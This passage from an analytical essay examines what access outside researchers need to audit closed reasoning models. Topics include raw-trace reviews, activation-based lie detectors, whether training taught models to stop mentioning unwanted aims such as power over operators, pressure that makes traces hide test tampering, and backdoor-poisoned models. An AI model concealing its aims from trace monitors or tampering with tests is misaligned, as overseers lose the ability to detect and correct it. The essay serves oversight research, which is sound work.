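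Computing is often a minor part of the cost. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards disabled, had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Staff time costs more, both for the people who prepare the test and interpret the transcripts and for the developer's employees who support them. For the Hugging Face review, the investigators spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers during an unusually busy period. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* suggests that a dedicated liaison and standard terms would save some of this time, because the two sides now often negotiate each evaluation from scratch.

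### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator would avoid several problems of the Hugging Face review. Someone who works inside the company for months can notice that a dataset is incomplete, learn how the systems work and ask for another experiment when the first one fails. The traces can also stay inside the company. But the longer evaluators work there, the more they depend on the company's goodwill, and the harder it becomes to publish something the company dislikes.

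Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards that would suit this arrangement. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between jobs at auditors and developers. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and a separate body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The right to publish error rates without the company's approval would matter most for process supervision.

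These are the arrangements so far, and what each permits:

| Arrangement | What outsiders have received | Can they train a model on scores for its raw trace? |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood's review | About 1,300 transcripts with raw traces, read at OpenAI | No |
| METR's monitoring tests | GPT-5's reasoning, for OpenAI monitors only | No |
| AISI's tests | Early access to GPT-6 Astra with its cyber filters off | No public sign of it |
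| Research programmes | Free use of the ordinary interface | No |
| Fine-tuning services | Training on examples or, for o4-mini, on the customer's own grader | No, only on steps in the visible answer |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledges from Anthropic and OpenAI | No known commitment to allow it |

All of these serve evaluation or product development, and none was designed for training experiments. An evaluator can often judge whether a model is safe to release by testing it as it is, but a process supervision researcher who wants to know what a different reward would have produced needs a second model trained with that reward. The embedded evaluators are best placed to ask for one, because they will already have the security clearance, the contacts and the time. Giving them a small training budget would probably cost a developer less than the credits that METR used in six days.

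## Which questions need the weights, and which need the training record?

An embedded evaluator with a training budget could study whether a different reward would have produced a better model, which is the most expensive question to answer in process supervision. Many others can be answered with much less. The table lists nine questions about a closed reasoning model and the least access needed to answer each.

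| Question | Least access that would answer it | Who has that access | Nearest substitute | What the substitute leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it judge steps well? | Its answers, on solutions the researcher supplies | Any customer | A published test of another version | Whether this version does as well |
| Are its traces legible? | A random sample of raw traces | The developer and, sometimes, invited evaluators | Reasoning summaries | Whether the summariser tidied the text |
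| How often does a right answer rest on a wrong step? | Raw traces and expert labels | The developer and, sometimes, invited evaluators | Solutions the model writes in its visible answer | Whether the hidden reasoning contains the same mistakes |
| Do its steps cause its answers? | Raw traces and the power to change a step and sample again | The developer | Resampling on open-weight or distilled models | Whether the closed model relies on its text as much |
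| Does its internal computation depart from its text? | Activations and the power to alter them | The developer | Probes and steering on open-weight models | How often the closed model does this, and on which problems |
| Would process rewards beat outcome rewards at frontier scale? | Matched training runs from one early checkpoint, with the developer's data and reward code | The developer | Training runs on small open models | Whether scale and longer traces change the result |
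| How much pressure on traces makes them misleading? | Training runs with different amounts of pressure, and traces from their checkpoints | The developer | The same experiment on small open models | How fast a frontier model changes, and how much pressure it received |
| Did earlier training remove evidence from the traces? | An earlier checkpoint, the training data, the reward code and its logs | The developer | Many traces from the finished model | Whether silence means there was nothing to mention |
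| Why did a habit appear, such as greater control over the trace? | Checkpoints, training data and logs | The developer | Olmo's public checkpoints and data | Whether the closed model's habit had the same cause |

The first four questions need neither the weights nor the training record. A developer could let outsiders answer them by showing researchers raw traces and letting them edit and continue those traces on the developer's servers. Only one question depends mainly on the model's internal values. The last four are about training, so publishing the finished weights wouldn't answer them. Michaelov and colleagues similarly consider research on internal mechanisms impossible with a closed model and only sometimes possible with open weights, because it may also require the training data or code.

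### The general argument and its critics

The best-known argument for deeper access comes from a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues. They point out that a query can reveal a failure, but no finite number of queries can rule out failures without further assumptions. A developer that knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Their example is a model that panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, an auditor can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't pander. With access to activations, the auditor can test whether a classifier can use them to identify the user as conservative or liberal. If it can't, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander, although the classifier may be too weak to find the information.

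*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) objects that Casper and colleagues give no concrete method for such an audit, and proposes one. The method often found substantial bias in models that had shown little in ordinary query tests. A different kind of query test then confirmed the bias, so the right queries could have revealed it, but the auditors knew which queries to use only after examining the models' internals.

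*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more sceptical about deep access, arguing that auditors should at least be able to query the model but often don't need the whole training pipeline. Auditors can't determine how a model behaves from its training data and methods, because the same data or method can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. But the finished model doesn't show what its developer was trying to do.

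The paper's example is Facebook's News Feed. Around 2017, one of its ranking formulas gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who saw the formula earlier could at least have asked the company to justify it. An auditor who sees a reasoning model's reward code can likewise ask the developer to justify what it rewards.

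In the newest reply, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three audits to measure how much access helps. They varied how much of the model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large a detector it could train. For estimating how differently a model treats two groups, more queries helped most and internal access added little.

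In another of the audits, the developer sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Each of several deeper kinds of access helped. The models were tiny classifiers with five inputs, so this is only weak evidence about language models. It is still relevant when a developer hands over "raw traces" for inspection, because access to activations would make it harder to pass off an edited trace as the original.

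### Does the internal computation depart from the text?

The third audit in the study by Goyal and colleagues comes closest to addressing this question. They trained detectors to spot lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the auditor can see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
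|---|---|---|
| Text and token probabilities only | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

One hundred transcripts with the values from the hidden layer nearest the output were slightly more useful than 3,000 transcripts without them. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, although one model, Mistral, kept improving. Researchers could therefore get most of the benefit by asking a developer for one layer's values on a small set of transcripts, which is a much smaller request than asking for the weights.

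The detectors had mostly learned to recognise the one kind of lie used in training, where a system prompt told the model to deceive. When Goyal and colleagues tried them on other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knew something, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, the score was near chance on two of the models. Extra training data tended to make this worse.

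Process supervision would have the same difficulty. To train a detector for written steps that don't match the model's computation, a researcher needs examples in which the two are known to differ. The easiest way to get them is to tell the model to write a false derivation, but the detector may then learn only to recognize when a model is following that instruction. Such a detector would be of little use when a model's written steps differ from its computation without the model being told to make them differ.

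This is why the table includes the ability to alter activations as well as read them. In the bakery problem, a researcher could find the internal values that seem to represent 28 rolls, change them to represent 30, and leave the written "48 − 20 = 28" untouched. If the model then answers $60, the answer came from the internal value, and the written step had little influence on it. If it still answers $56, it probably took the 28 from the written step. The test doesn't require examples of dishonest reasoning, but it does require running the model with access to its internals.

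Both patterns occur in open-weight models, but researchers can't use those models to determine how common each pattern is in a closed model. The usefulness of a PRM's scores for the closed model depends on those frequencies.

### Did earlier training remove evidence from the traces?

Suppose an investigator reads 3,000 independently sampled raw traces from a closed model and finds that none mentions an unwanted aim, such as gaining power over its operators. If the model mentions the aim in a share *p* of its traces, the chance that all 3,000 are silent is

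(1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>.

This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The investigator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the aim appears in fewer than about one in 1,000 of the model's traces.

Even that claim depends on how the investigator collected and read the traces. If the 3,000 traces came from only 30 prompts, and the traces from each prompt either all included the mention or all omitted it, there would effectively be 30 observations and the limit would be 9.5%. If the reader, probably another model, misses one mention in five, the limit rises to about 0.125%.

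The larger problem is that the traces measure how often the model mentions the aim, and the investigator wants to know whether it has the aim. Suppose the investigator starts with these beliefs:

| Possibility | Belief before reading | Chance of 3,000 silent traces | Belief after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never had the aim | 90% | 100% | 94.7% |
| It has the aim and mentions it in 1% of traces | 5% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
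| It has the aim but training taught it never to mention it | 5% | 100% | 5.3% |

Reading the traces rules out a model whose traces openly mention its aim. It can't distinguish a model that never had the aim from one trained not to mention it, so three million traces that don't mention the aim would still leave the last figure at 5.3%.

Comparison with an earlier checkpoint could help. Suppose 30 of 3,000 traces from before the final stage of training mention the aim, and none do afterward. Chance can't explain that drop, so training changed something, but it may have removed the aim or only the sentences about it.

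The reward code shows whether a grader could read the traces. If none could, training didn't directly penalize sentences that mentioned the aim, although penalties on the output can still change the trace. If a grader could read them, the investigator can check the logs to see whether attempts that mentioned the aim scored lower than similar attempts that didn't. The last step is to test how both checkpoints behave. If the later one pursues the aim as often as the earlier one but no longer writes about it, training removed the evidence of the problem without fixing it.

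Access to an earlier version of a model can be more useful than deeper access to the final one. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) studied 108 models, each poisoned during fine-tuning to go wrong on one of 141 tasks, and tried to identify that task. Comparing each model's token probabilities with those of its base model worked better than comparing the two models' internal states. Comparing internal states ranked the right task in the top three every time only when the auditor also had cleanly fine-tuned models for comparison. Poisoning is a different problem from missing admissions, but investigating either means looking for a change, which requires something to compare the model with.

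The right checkpoint may be hard to choose because developers often train a model to imitate selected examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. For Qwen3, Alibaba dropped traces that showed guesswork or whose reasoning disagreed with the answer. The remaining traces contain few admissions of guessing, and no later checkpoint would show what was removed.

It also matters who has the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a statistical test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. If a regulator presumes that a model's traces are trustworthy, outsiders will nearly always fail to prove otherwise, because the developer has the checkpoint and the logs. If the developer has to show that training didn't suppress anything, it has a reason to hand them over. For this question, that choice probably matters more than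 whether the investigator reads 3,000 traces or 30,000.

### How much pressure makes traces misleading?

A researcher could study this question with a dose-response experiment. They would train several copies of a model with a known bad habit, such as tampering with tests. A grader that penalizes any mention of the habit would score a different share of each copy's attempts, for instance none, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. At regular checkpoints, the researcher would measure how often each copy tampers and how often it mentions tampering in its trace. If the mentions fall faster than the tampering, the traces have become misleading.

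A university can run this experiment on a small open model. To apply the result to a closed model, it would need to know how large a dose that model received. In its review of OpenAI's accidental grading, Redwood Research suggests a figure that would help:

*relative effect* = (average difference in reward when the grader can see the trace) / (standard deviation of the reward during training).

If seeing the trace changes the reward by 0.0005 on average and the standard deviation is 0.5, the relative effect is 0.001. A developer could publish this figure without disclosing how long it trained the model, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive.

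Very different kinds of pressure can produce the same average, so the figure isn't enough by itself. A difference of 0.0005 could come from a tiny change to the reward on every attempt, or from a full point deducted on one attempt out of 2,000. The tiny changes might have no noticeable effect, but if the full-point deductions all fell on attempts that mentioned the same thing, they could teach the model exactly which sentence to avoid. Someone has to read the logged rewards alongside the traces to tell these cases apart.

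Other training settings, such as the KL penalty that Golechha and colleagues used in only one of their two runs, may change how a model responds to the same dose. Outsiders don't know whether the developer of a closed model used such a penalty or how strong it was. A curve measured on open models is therefore useful mainly as a warning about certain settings, which the developer would have to check.

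### Would process rewards win at frontier scale?

The finished weights of a frontier model are a poor starting point for comparing step rewards with outcome rewards, because the developer has already trained the model, probably for a long time and mostly on outcomes. Adding step rewards at that stage would show whether they improve a model that already reasons well, but not which reward would have taught it to reason better.

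A fair test would start from the checkpoint just before reinforcement learning. Researchers would train one copy with outcome rewards and another with both outcome and step rewards, using the same questions and the same total computing, including the step scorer's. Each version would need several runs because training results can vary by chance. The researchers would then compare accuracy and count the wrong steps behind correct answers, a count that most earlier comparisons left out.

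A developer could first run the comparison at 1%, 3% and 10% of the size of a frontier run and see whether the gap between the rewards grows, shrinks or changes sign. There is good reason to pay for the full run if step rewards steadily close the gap as size increases, but little reason if they trail by about the same margin at every size.

Public experiments could cover only the small models in this series. Longer traces might favour step rewards, but they also give a model more opportunities to exploit the scorer. The jump in trace control with GPT-6 Astra shows that a trend in a small open model can reverse in a large closed one.

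### Will open models soon be good enough?

Researchers can already use open models to answer most questions about what *can* happen. They have used them to show that a single sentence can redirect a solution and that a model can have its answer before it writes anything. As open models improve, they will become better substitutes for closed models on questions that depend on ability, such as whether hard problems still require written steps. Olmo is better than any closed model for studying how a habit develops, and OpenAI itself used it to show how control over the trace changes during training.

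Researchers can't learn what happened to one model during training by studying a different open model, however strong it is. For example, even a perfect open-weight rival wouldn't help Anthropic find out whether its reward code trained Claude to leave something out.

Most open models are also released without their training records, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge. In its report on Qwen3, for instance, Alibaba doesn't say whether the preference rewards in the final stage applied to the reasoning trace. So the objection is strongest for fully open models, which are still some way behind in capability.

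### Can developers answer these questions themselves?

The labs that train these models can answer all nine questions, and so far they have often been the only ones to try. OpenAI measured how monitorability changed during its own large training runs, which no outsider could have done, and it built the tool that found its grading error. Its staff also know details that would take a visitor weeks to learn.

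Someone who can answer a question may not ask it in time. Anthropic's larger error exposed traces to the reward code in three models. Redwood Research estimates that noticing it in the earlier models would have taken a few person-hours, and that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a process to catch such faults before training. The estimate's author speculates that many teams were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. If so, Anthropic needed someone assigned to check them, and an outsider could do that job.

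Developers also choose which results to publish. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that lasting outside access makes it harder for them to report only the most favourable runs. But access on the developer's terms only partly solves this. Goyal and colleagues report that the visitors in the Hugging Face investigation had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance.

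The developer should probably run the large experiments. Outsiders should have a say in which ones it runs, and should be able to inspect the code and publish the results, even embarrassing ones.

### Are weights of any use without the computing?

This objection is largely correct for two rows of the table. At the scale of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, three runs with each kind of reward would take about 600,000 GPU-hours, or $1.2 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour, and current frontier runs are probably much larger. A university that received the weights of a frontier model could not afford the comparison, and might struggle even to run the model. Measuring the effect of pressure on traces at full scale would also be too expensive.

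The other rows require far fewer resources, because they involve running a model or reading records instead of training. The lie detectors in Goyal and colleagues' study had between 1,200 and 30,000 parameters, few enough for an ordinary laptop, and with 3,000 transcripts the largest did only slightly better than the smallest. Running the language model to get the activations takes the most compute, but the developer could do that once and share the values. To check whether a grader can see the trace, someone has to read the code and a sample of the inputs.

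Developers can also lend computing power, as OpenAI did with its credits for the Hugging Face investigators. But a deleted checkpoint or reward log can't be replaced, so a developer that deletes them to save storage makes some of these questions permanently unanswerable. Keeping them costs little compared with retraining the model, and a developer could commit to doing so now, before it has agreed with anyone about who may see them.
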